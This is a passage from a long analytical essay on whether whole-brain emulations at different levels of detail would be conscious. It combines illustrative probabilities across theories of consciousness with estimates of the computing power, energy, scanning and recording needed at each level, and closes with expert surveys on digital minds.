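Even if the theories are right about the pattern and the builder knows it, their agreement concerns only the critical level. The builder has to choose the simulation level, which can be finer. In the earlier example, synapses 10% too weak were enough to stop a broadcast from igniting.

Kanai and Ma, who defend the possibility of conscious simulations, set a demanding standard for implementing a computation. They require the machine's states to follow the right transitions for every input and disturbance that the computation covers, not just to match a single recorded run.

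An emulation can match a brain's activity for a time without having the organisation that produced it. For example, a level 4 emulation might reproduce a rested person's brain activity perfectly for one minute, but include neither noradrenaline nor a formula for its effects. If something then frightened the person, a rush of noradrenaline in the original brain would change how neurons in many areas respond. The emulation would lack this change, so its activity would soon stop resembling the original's.

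The 0.75 in the calculation was a credence about the critical level, so it doesn't cover this kind of failure. Suppose, again for illustration, that the builder is 80% sure that a level 4 emulation would reproduce the right organisation, given that this organisation is all it needs to be conscious. The chance that this particular emulation is conscious is then 0.45 × 0.80, or 0.36.

Ordinary neuroscience can reduce this doubt, but not the doubts about functionalism. A builder might raise the 0.80 almost to 1 by carefully comparing the model with real tissue, in frightened animals as well as resting ones.

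### The functionalists' replies

A functionalist can object that these doubts would apply equally to the person's blood group or the weight of their skull, which theories of consciousness also leave out and nobody worries about omitting. On this view, a detail deserves attention only if there is some positive reason to think it matters. Kanai and Ma rely on the same idea when they demand that sceptics name what a simulation lacks.

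This is right about each detail on its own, but there are many candidates, and small chances add up. Suppose that below level 4 there are ten features of neurons that might matter to experience, each with an independent 3% chance of mattering. The chance that none of them matters is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. A builder could therefore think every proposal was far-fetched and still end up close to the illustrative 0.75. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted every theory that requires a particular substrate.

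A better reply is based on medical evidence. Anaesthetics that act on different molecules can all remove consciousness, and they also disrupt communication across the brain. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it to disease or surgery remain conscious, while much smaller injuries to the brainstem can cause a coma. Magnetic pulses that disturb activity in one brain area can change what a person is aware of. In each case, consciousness seems to vary with how brain activity is organised, and having neurons with the right chemistry isn't enough.

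These findings are good evidence that organisation is *necessary*. They don't show that it is sufficient without the chemistry, because the chemistry was present in every patient. Similarly, the fact that people die when their hearts stop shows that circulation is necessary for life, but not that any liquid could replace blood.

Sleep raises the same problem. A sleeping brain has almost the same wiring as it had while awake, but very different concentrations of several neuromodulators. As with drugs and hormones, the chemistry and the firing change together, so either could explain the loss of consciousness.

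The last reply is that proponents of substrate views have yet to say which detail matters and why. This is a fair complaint about Block's biological theory, which Mandelbaum takes seriously but still calls "extremely underspecified". He also doubts one of the arguments for it. Block thinks functionalism is weakened by the fact that nobody can explain how a pattern of brain activity could be the same thing as a feeling. Mandelbaum answers that the biological theory seems to have the same problem, since explaining how electrochemical signalling could be a feeling is no easier.

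Other substrate views are specific, though they may be wrong. Integrated information theory has a formula, and McFadden names a physical field. Vagueness isn't always evidence that a theory is false. "Something about living tissue matters" must be at least as probable as any exact version of it, just as "someone in the building took the keys" is at least as probable as "the caretaker took them". But vagueness does make a theory useless for choosing a level of detail. A builder who gives Block's theory a 20% chance can't use it to decide whether to include ion channels, because an emulation on an ordinary computer would fail the theory's condition with or without them.

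### How much confidence survives

If software can be conscious at all, the theories' agreement justifies some confidence. Rival theorists have found plausible conditions that involve nothing finer than the firing of neurons, the medical evidence fits those conditions, and nobody has a strong case that experience depends directly on proteins or single molecules. On that assumption, a credence of about 0.75 in level 4 or coarser seems reasonable. It shouldn't be much higher, because the theories more often failed to address finer detail than ruled it out, and because dendritic integration theory is a serious candidate at level 5.

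The theories' agreement does very little to raise the probability that a level 4 emulation is conscious. Someone with the illustrative credences should think it slightly more likely than not that the emulation isn't conscious, even if it reproduces the brain's organisation perfectly. If they aren't sure that it does, they should put the chance that it is conscious at about 0.36. A functionalist will start from a higher probability, and a follower of Tononi from one close to zero.

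A 0.36 chance of consciousness is alarmingly high for a laboratory that plans painful experiments on emulated mice. Moving to level 3 wouldn't reduce the risk much, because several of the theories have critical levels of 3 or coarser. The same 0.36 is a poor prospect for a person who hopes to wake up as an emulation. On these figures, finer detail could raise it by at most 0.24: 0.15 from the chance that experience depends on something below level 4, and 0.09 from the chance that a level 4 copy doesn't work properly. Added detail can't change the remaining 0.40 chance that no practicable software would be conscious.

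## What finer detail costs

The finer detail that might improve these odds requires computing power, which researchers can roughly estimate. It also requires brain measurements that nobody yet knows how to make at the finer levels.

### Counting the operations

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to emulate a human brain by counting the items the software must update, such as connections or molecules. They multiply this count by the number of arithmetic operations in each update and the number of updates per second needed to keep pace with a living brain.

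At level 6, for example, they divide the brain's neurons into 10¹⁶ compartments and track 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ concentrations. Updating one concentration takes about 1,000 operations, and the software does this 10,000 times a second:

10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second

| Level | Items to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Printed total per second | Earliest year for $1 million, as projected in 2008 |
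|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7 | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8 | 10²⁰ protein states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9 | 10²¹ states and locations | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
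| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

The factors for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. The total for level 5 is ambiguous, because Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating a compartment for a whole millisecond takes a thousand operations, which would make the total 10²¹. They call their estimates "quite debatable" and don't worry much about a factor of ten, since it would delay an emulation by only about five years. But the gap between levels 4 and 5 could be ten or a hundred times smaller than in the printed totals.

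The computation needed for level 5 also depends on how finely the builder divides each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's dendrites and cell body affect each other. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million operations a second as a point neuron and 4 million with five compartments. On those figures, a simple level 5 model needs about thirteen times as much computation as a level 4 model.

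This kind of model needs less computing power and might be enough for dendritic integration theory. A builder who thinks the exact distribution of ion channels along every branch matters would need hundreds of compartments or more, and correspondingly more computing power.

### The 2008 dates and today's machines

The dates in the table are now mostly of historical interest. Sandberg and Bostrom projected when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level. For the earlier dates, they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers at the time. For the later dates, they assumed that this takes 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. For a project with $1 billion to spend, they subtracted about 11 years from the earlier dates and 19 from the later ones.

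A billion-dollar project should therefore have been able to afford level 4 in 2008 on the fast trend, or in 2023 on the slow one. The slow trend was much closer to what happened. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) lists El Capitan, an American supercomputer, at 1.809 exaflop/s, or 1.809 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at about $600 million.

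Billion-dollar machines were projected to be fast enough for level 5 in 2022 at the earliest, or in 2049 on the slow trend. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list, reached 2.198 exaflop/s. That is about 4,500 times too slow for a human brain at level 5. If the slow trend continues, billion-dollar machines will be fast enough around 2050, roughly when Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation if level 5 proved sufficient.

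Companies that train AI usually leave their clusters off the supercomputer rankings, and some are faster than the machines listed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips, could in theory exceed 100 exaflop/s. That would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 100, but the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic used for the rankings. Nobody has shown that a brain model at level 5 would tolerate this loss of precision.

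### The electricity bill

An emulation's power consumption in watts is the number of operations it needs per second divided by the number its hardware performs per joule. An efficient supercomputer performs about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse, as the most efficient in June 2026, at 7.328 × 10¹⁰. KAIROS is small, however, and reaching 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 330 of them. El Capitan, which could handle level 4 on its own, performs 6.09 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule.

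| Level | Power at 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule | Power at KAIROS's efficiency | Power at El Capitan's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 kilowatts | 14 kilowatts | 16 kilowatts |
| 4 | 14 megawatts | 14 megawatts | 16 megawatts |
| 5 | 143 gigawatts | 136 gigawatts | 164 gigawatts |
| 6 | 143 terawatts | 136 terawatts | 164 terawatts |

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. Emulating one at level 4 would take as much power as a small town, and at level 5 the output of well over a hundred large nuclear reactors. Level 6 would take roughly 40 times all the electricity the world generates, and level 10 would take about 350,000 times the power output of the Sun.

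Running the emulation more slowly reduces the size of the machine needed but not the energy used per second of simulated life. With enough memory, LineShine could in principle run a level 5 human brain about 4,500 times slower than real time. At that speed, one minute of simulated life would take about three days. At an assumed electricity price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a year of simulated life would cost about $12 million at level 4 and $120 billion at level 5, whether that year takes one year to run or several thousand.

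An emulation could need much less or much more hardware than El Capitan's headline speed suggests. According to IT-Online, El Capitan runs 9.2 times faster on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic. But both that benchmark and the headline one involve long runs of regular calculation, which suit the chips well. On another test, in which the processors spend most of their time fetching data, insideHPC reports that El Capitan reached only 17.41 petaflop/s, about 1% of its headline speed. At that efficiency, a level 4 emulation would need 57 El Capitans, instead of the roughly half of one that the headline speed suggests.

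### What large simulations have achieved

Brain simulations have so far been closer to the second kind of test. Researchers have run networks of point neurons as large as the human brain, though not in real time or with a real brain's wiring.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 |
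| Human-scale brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | About 32 |

The Fudan run used about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours to compute at the slowest speed. In a 2026 essay, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report with Zanichelli, still calls it the closest thing to a true model of a human brain (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, in blocks three millimetres across. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons have. By the roadmap's definitions, this is a level 4 simulation rather than an emulation, because nobody had measured which neuron connects to which.

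For the 2025 run, Tadashi Yamazaki, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each simulated neuron had many compartments, which puts the model at level 5. The run provides a rough independent check on the roadmap. Simulating the mouse cortex in real time would have taken about 32 Fugakus, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many, so a similar model would need around 2.5 × 10²². That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10²², but the agreement is partly luck, because the calculation counts Fugaku's full capacity, including time its processors spent waiting for data.

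Waiting is also the main reason for the slowdown in the Fudan run. Schons explains that each processor has to exchange signals with many others through cables that carry only so much data per second. This problem has been getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes processors about 240 times faster, memory about 10 times and links about 5 times.

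One remedy is to update a neuron or synapse only when a signal arrives. Most neurons fire just a few times a second, so a program that updates every synapse thousands of times a second does a lot of unnecessary work. Zanichelli and colleagues think this event-driven method could reduce the computation by a factor of a hundred or more. It helps level 4 more than level 5, because the voltages in level 5's detailed neurons keep changing between signals.

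The choice of method may explain why recent estimates differ so much. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that emulating a mouse brain in real time would take 5 to 10 petaflop/s, and a human brain about 10 exaflop/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The full report gives only about 0.1 petaflop/s for the mouse. Schons translates the higher figures into about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, using the simplest neuron models. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where Arkhipov works, similarly said that emulating a human brain would take an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away.

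### Scanning a brain in enough detail

Besides a computer, a builder needs data about the brain, which at level 4 mostly means tracing its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, could image a mouse brain in about four years if they ran continuously. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, these would cost at least $24 billion, excluding staff and maintenance.

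The images would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes, depending on how much data each image point needs. Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Software can compress such images up to 128-fold while leaving the neurons traceable, which would make the scan small enough for large data centres to store. But a builder who doesn't yet know which details matter can't safely keep only the wiring.

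Tracing neurons is expensive because people have to correct the software's mistakes. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for small animals today. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons puts the cost of checking one at about $1,000. He calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

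The mouse target may be within reach. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, reportedly lets people check 84 times as much tissue in the same time, which would cut the $1,000 checking cost to about $12. But at that price, checking a human brain would still cost about $1 trillion. Schons expects AI to remove most of the checking. He estimates that the first human wiring diagram would then cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions. His optimistic estimate for the first complete human emulation is tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, but he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

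All of this produces a wiring diagram, which is enough to start on level 4. The diagram leaves out the strength of each synapse, one of the most important missing details, but electron microscope images give evidence of it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse in these images reliably predicted its strength. Level 5 also needs the density of each kind of ion channel along the neuron, which electron microscopes barely show.

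The most promising alternative is expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which pushes its parts far enough apart to distinguish them with an ordinary light microscope. They also label chosen proteins with coloured dyes, and have so far imaged more than 20 kinds in the same piece of mouse brain. But level 7 of the roadmap includes about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in every compartment.

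Each colour also adds another full set of images. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that scanning a human brain in one year would produce 600 terabits of data a second in greyscale, and 18,000 terabits a second in 30 colours. By level 10, storage alone makes emulation infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes for each molecule's type, position, velocity and state, so 10²⁵ molecules would need about 19,000 times the world's total storage.

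### Recording a brain in action

A scan shows a brain at a single moment, so it can't directly show how a neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers need recordings from living brains for that, and these fall much further short of what an emulation requires than scans do. The largest recordings of individual neurons in mice cover about a million cells, roughly 1% of the brain, and measure each cell twice a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, more than eight million times as many as in the mouse recordings.

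Money alone won't close this gap, because light scatters in brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The scattering means microscopes can resolve individual cells only in the top millimetre or so. Brain chemistry is even harder to record. Researchers have identified between 500 and 850 peptides (short chains of amino acids, many of which carry signals) in the mouse brain, but they can track only a handful in a living animal.

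Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where both can be measured, and applying the result to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this speculative. The method suits level 4 better than the finer levels, because predicting how a cell fires is easier than predicting the thousands of internal quantities that make it fire that way.

### Unknown parameters

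The builder has to estimate every parameter that they can't measure. According to Schons, even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and a detailed one often has millions. Finer models can be less accurate because they have more parameters to estimate.

Suppose a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the product of ten internal properties. One builder measures the rate directly, with an error of about 10%, and puts it into a level 4 model that leaves the properties out. Another builds a level 5 model and estimates each property with an error of 10%. If those errors are independent, the typical error in the level 5 model's firing rate is 10% × √10, or about 32%, so the more detailed model predicts the neuron's behaviour less accurately.

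The second builder could also measure the firing rate and adjust the ten properties until the model matches it. But many combinations will match, and the measurement doesn't show which one the real neuron has.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed how serious this problem is in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They modelled a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs, using only three model neurons, which fire in a fixed order. They simulated every combination of several versions of each neuron and several strengths for each synapse, more than 20 million in all.

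About a fifth of the combinations produced a rhythm with the right order. Roughly 450,000, or 2% of all the combinations, also matched the timing recorded from real animals. Some of these circuits produced almost indistinguishable rhythms with very different synapses and neurons. A researcher who found one of them by adjusting the parameters would have a model that matched the recordings, but very little reason to think it was the right one.

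This result is partly reassuring, because if hundreds of thousands of circuits can produce the same rhythm, a builder doesn't have to find the exact original. Real animals probably differ from one another in the same way. But two circuits that behave alike under one set of conditions may behave differently when the temperature changes or a drug is added. This matters for an emulation of a particular person, which has to respond as that person would even in situations that nobody recorded.

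The Blue Brain Project, which spent years building detailed models of rat cortex, ran into this problem on a much larger scale. Its most significant recent model has 4.2 million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and the team adjusted the ion channels in each type of cell to reproduce laboratory recordings. The simulated tissue then behaved in many ways like real tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't confirm the underlying mechanisms, since other settings could have produced similar activity.

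Searching for good parameters also takes computing power, which the estimates above leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to give a general figure because the amount varies so much with the model and the data. Prinz and her colleagues needed 20 million simulations to cover a coarse grid of settings for three neurons. Modern methods are far more efficient, but they can't recover information that the recordings don't contain.

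Coarse models are not better in general. A level 6 model with accurate parameters would remain accurate during the rush of noradrenaline that caused the level 4 emulation to fail in the earlier example. Detail adds constraints as well as unknowns, because ion channels obey known physical laws and neurons of the same type tend to have similar channels. The finer model is worth building once measurements are good enough for us to benefit from the extra detail.

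Until then, choosing a finer level as a precaution is less safe than it seems. A finer emulation is sure to contain everything a coarser one does only if it is accurate. If consciousness depends on the pattern of firing, a badly fitted level 5 model could lose that pattern where a well-fitted level 4 model would have kept it.

### One brain at level 5 or ten thousand at level 4

According to the roadmap's printed totals, the computing power needed to run one human brain at level 5 could run 10,000 at level 4 (10²² ÷ 10¹⁸). Running one at level 6 would take 1,000 times as much computing power as at level 5.

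The ratio of 10,000 is uncertain. It falls to 1,000 with the corrected total for level 4, and to 100 with the lower reading of level 5 as well. With five compartments per neuron, it could be about 13. It could also exceed 10,000 if event-driven methods greatly reduce the compute that level 4 needs. A builder should therefore check which level 5 model is available before choosing it over 10,000 coarse emulations.

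Emulating a smaller animal brain takes less computing power, but the ratio between levels of detail stays the same. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, and assume that the computing power required falls in proportion. A laboratory could then run a thousand mice at level 4 with the computing power needed for one human at that level. A single mouse at level 5 would need as much as ten humans at level 4.

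Memory needs differ far less between the two levels than processing needs do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain takes 8,000 terabytes at level 4 and 10,000 at level 5, so running ten thousand level 4 brains at once would need about 8,000 times as much memory as running one at level 5. A builder with a machine of fixed size would run out of memory long before processing power. It might be more practical to run a few coarse emulations for much longer, or faster than real time if the links between chips allow it.

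The scanning budget also limits the trade. Ten thousand copies of one person need only one scan, but emulating ten thousand different people would require a scan of each. At $10 billion per scan, the low end of Schons's estimate for later wiring diagrams, that would cost $100 trillion. Unless scanning becomes far cheaper, the ten thousand coarse emulations would nearly all be copies of the same few brains.

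## Putting a probability on each level

A builder can't wait for the theories of consciousness to agree, but can express the disagreement as probabilities by asking how likely each level is to be the coarsest one that is enough. A level is enough if the most accurate emulation possible at that level would be conscious. One possible answer is that no feasible software is enough. Exactly one answer is true, so the probabilities add up to 1.

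### Adding up from coarse to fine

The figures below are illustrative. As in the earlier example, "no practicable software" has a probability of 0.40 and level 4 or coarser has 0.45. The remaining 0.15 is split between levels 5 and 6.

| Coarsest level that would be enough | Credence | Chance that an emulation at this level is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or coarser | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
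| 5 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| No practicable software | 0.40 | Stays at 0.60 however fine the detail |

The last column is a running total. A level 5 emulation is conscious if level 5 is the coarsest level that is enough, but also if level 4 or level 3 would have done. Its chance is therefore 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.10, or 0.55. If p(k) is the credence that level k is the coarsest that is enough, the chance for an emulation at level L is:

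F(L) = p(3 or coarser) + p(4) + … + p(L)

Level 3 gets only 0.10, even though several theories have a critical level of 3 or coarser, because a level 3 model averages away the individual spikes that produce a broadcast or a feedback loop in the brain. Even the best level 3 model might therefore never produce the pattern these theories require. If engineers could get a brain-like broadcast running in level 3 software, much of the 0.35 would move up a row. A laboratory that wants an emulated mouse to feel nothing shouldn't rely on the 0.10 until it has checked its model for such a broadcast.

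Levels 7 to 10 get a probability of zero because none of the theories compared earlier requires them. A cautious builder might reserve 0.01 or 0.02 for a theory that nobody has proposed yet, and the curve would then rise slightly after level 6.

### Why the curve never falls, and why it stops

F(L) can't fall as L gets finer, because each finer level adds a credence and credences are never negative. This assumes that an accurate finer emulation contains whatever makes a coarser one conscious.

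Chandaria and colleagues prove a related result for their own five-level hierarchy. They first assume that any system that meets the condition for consciousness at a finer level also meets the condition at the next coarser one. Let C be the claim that a system meets the coarser condition, D the claim that it meets the finer one, and e the evidence. Then:

P(C | e) = P(D | e) + P(C | not D, e) × P(not D | e)

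The last term can't be negative, so P(C | e) is at least as large as P(D | e). If two people disagree only about whether the coarser or the finer level is critical, the one who thinks the coarser level is critical must therefore be at least as confident as the other that the system is conscious.

Chandaria and colleagues then relax the assumption because it has counterexamples. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome is awake and thinking but can't move, so the right computation is present without the behaviour. A simple organism might regulate its own body very well without having anything like a global workspace.

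These cases are less of a problem for the builder's curve, which concerns copies of one working brain. That brain already has the broadcasts, the loops and the firing, and a level 5 model that captures its dendrites accurately should reproduce all three. So the builder doesn't have to assume that every possible creature with fine organisation also has coarse organisation.

Finer detail can lower the chance of consciousness, though, because a real model may be inaccurate. If a(L) is the chance that a level L model works as intended, the chance that it is conscious is roughly F(L) × a(L). For the level 4 model in the earlier example, this gives 0.36. A level 5 model is more likely to be conscious only if its chance of working is above 0.36 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.65. This estimate is too simple because it treats every faulty model as unconscious, and a damaged emulation might still feel something.

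The curve stops at 0.60 because the other 0.40 is mainly the probability assigned to substrate views, on which adding detail to software doesn't make it conscious. Under Chandaria and colleagues' scheme, if consciousness requires a particular substrate, a sign of consciousness counts only when that substrate produces it. More agreement among functionalists wouldn't raise the 0.60 limit either, since they already assume that software can be conscious.

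### A sceptic and a functionalist

People who disagree about substrates will draw very different curves. In this second illustration, the sceptic finds integrated information theory and the life-based theories convincing, while the functionalist assigns all the substrate views a combined probability of only 0.10.

| Coarsest level that would be enough | Sceptic's credence | Sceptic's running total | Functionalist's credence | Functionalist's running total |
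|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or coarser | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| No practicable software | 0.80 | Stays at 0.20 | 0.10 | Stays at 0.90 |

The functionalist gives a level 4 emulation a 0.80 probability of being conscious, and the sceptic gives it 0.10. Moving to level 6 adds 0.10 to both estimates, which doubles the sceptic's and raises the functionalist's by an eighth. On the first set of figures, the same move added 0.15.

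The gains are equal only because of the figures chosen. In general, finer detail can add no more than the difference between the ceiling and the probability at level 4. A sceptic with a ceiling of 0.20 therefore has little to gain from it, whatever they think about dendrites. A functionalist could gain much more if they agree with Mandelbaum that the mind consists of the functions of things smaller than neurons, since they might have a ceiling of 0.90 and a probability of only 0.20 at level 4.

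### Drawing the required level at random

Published models cover parts of this calculation. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) forecast when human brain emulation might arrive. It repeated its calculation 100,000 times, each time randomly drawing a required level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future trend in computing power, and dates when the necessary scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived in a run once the scanning, the neuroscience and enough affordable computing power were all available. Among the runs in which it arrived, the median date was 2064.

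Sandberg based the required level on the 2007 workshop's consensus. He put the average "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side", or around level 5, with a variance of one level. If the draws follow a bell curve with an average of exactly 5, and each is rounded to the nearest level, there is a 7% probability that the required level is 3 or lower. The probability is 31% for level 4 or lower, 69% for level 5 or lower and 93% for level 6 or lower.

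This curve reaches 100% because it concerns only what a brain emulation needs to *function*, so substrate views of consciousness don't affect it, and because Sandberg left out the possibility that brains can't be emulated at all. He thought nobody could estimate that possibility and that it wouldn't affect the date if emulation proved feasible.

A builder can add the ceiling missing from Sandberg's running totals, which is the chance that practicable software can be conscious at all. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.60 and that, if such software can be conscious, an emulation is conscious exactly when it functions properly. Multiplying the totals by 0.60 gives 0.04 at level 3, 0.19 at level 4, 0.41 at level 5 and 0.56 at level 6. Moving from level 4 to level 6 then adds 0.37, more than twice as much as on the first set of figures.

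The first set gives level 4 a higher probability because consciousness may need less than full function. A copy that lost some of the original's skills could still have experiences. A builder who doubts this should use a curve closer to Sandberg's.

### Weighting theories and weighting levels

Sandberg's model provides no way to weigh one theory of consciousness against another. The Digital Consciousness Model (January 2026) is meant to provide one. Shiller and colleagues run a separate calculation for each of its thirteen perspectives. Every calculation starts from a prior of 1/6, which is the probability they give to consciousness before looking at the evidence. Experts then judge whether a system has each of 206 observable properties, called indicators. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as self-modelling, which are in turn evidence for or against consciousness.

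Two numbers determine how much a feature matters on a given perspective. "Support" is how much more common the feature is among conscious systems than among unconscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rarely unconscious systems have it. Finding a feature that has high support and high demandingness is good evidence of consciousness. If a feature is common in both conscious and unconscious systems, finding it is weak evidence, but its absence can be useful evidence against consciousness.

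The perspectives diverge widely on chickens. The probability that a chicken is conscious was 0.20 on higher-order theory and 0.82 on the view that consciousness goes with controlling a body. The average was 0.49 when Shiller and colleagues weighted the perspectives by thirteen experts' ratings of their plausibility, and 0.47 when they weighted them equally.

Humans scored only 0.85. Shiller and colleagues attribute the lower human scores mostly to a shortage of good indicators for some perspectives. An emulation that matched a person on every indicator would therefore also score no more than 0.85, and one running on an ordinary computer would not meet some indicators, such as being made of carbon-based molecules.

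An average over perspectives also has a ceiling. With thirteen equal weights, one perspective that gives software almost no chance limits the average to 12/13, or 0.92. About five such perspectives would lower that limit to the builder's ceiling of 0.60.

Chandaria and colleagues' Bayesian network (September 2026) gives weights to levels of description instead of theories. For each of their five levels, the network estimates the chance that a system meets that level's condition for consciousness, given the evidence. The overall answer is a weighted average:

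P(conscious | e) = the sum, over the five levels, of P(this level is critical) × P(the system meets its condition | e)

The levels also affect one another. Before accounting for a level's own evidence, the standard settings give a system a 0.8 chance of meeting that level's condition if it meets the condition at the next finer level, and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't.

Their example of a fly uses made-up evidence to show how this works. The fly has all six indicators for regulating its own body and is closely engaged with its surroundings. It has only some of the computational indicators, since it plausibly has no model of itself and doesn't monitor its own thinking. With equal credence in all five levels, the answer is 0.913. With the same evidence, putting 40% on each of the two coarsest levels lowers the answer to 0.841, and putting 40% on each of the two finest raises it to 0.976.

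The probability that a brain emulation is conscious would be much more sensitive to the starting credences. Suppose an emulation on an ordinary computer certainly meets the behavioural and computational conditions and certainly fails the other three. Its probability of being conscious is then the combined credence in the first two levels, which is 0.40 with equal credences, 0.80 with the coarse weighting and at most 0.20 with the fine weighting.

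The network is therefore useful for finding the ceiling, but it doesn't separate the steps below it, because accurate level 4 and level 6 emulations both belong to its computational level. Sandberg's model separates the steps but has no ceiling. A builder needs both the ceiling and the separate steps, and so far has to combine them by hand.

### What experts believe

Expert surveys could replace some of these invented figures if they asked the builder's question, but none of the main ones does. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of about 1,800 professional philosophers asked whether mind uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, would be survival or death. Roughly twice as many chose or leaned towards death as towards survival. Their answers concern the roadmap's criterion 6c, whether the emulation continues the original person, so a philosopher who chose death could consistently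 believe that the emulation would be fully conscious.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked their 312 neuroscientists for the probability that someone could in theory create an emulation that accurately reproduces the original brain's "long-term memory behavior". They defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behavioural responses would be indistinguishable from the original's. The median answers, 40% without recordings from the living animal and 62% with them, are therefore evidence about function.

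Relying only on specialists wouldn't make these estimates much more precise. Expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling didn't correlate significantly with answers to the related question of whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode some memories. Respondents also tended to expect their colleagues to agree with them, with a correlation of 0.76 between their own estimates and their guesses about everyone else's. A builder who asks only a few people in the field could therefore get a misleading picture of what the field thinks.

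The most relevant survey is Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, because its questions were directly about experience. In February and March 2025, 67 people took it: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, explicitly including brain simulations. Participants considered only digital minds with at least roughly the same capacity for welfare as a typical human.

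Participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and put the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73%. Of the types of system they considered, they rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle.

The 90% is much higher than the illustrative ceiling of 0.60, partly because of the wording. "Any computer system" could include neuromorphic hardware, and "in principle" could include machines that nobody will ever be able to build. Someone who accepts integrated information theory could therefore agree that digital minds are possible and still deny that ordinary software can be conscious. Caviola and Saad also warn that their participants, some of whom they recruited through digital minds research groups, probably find digital minds more plausible or important than other experts do.

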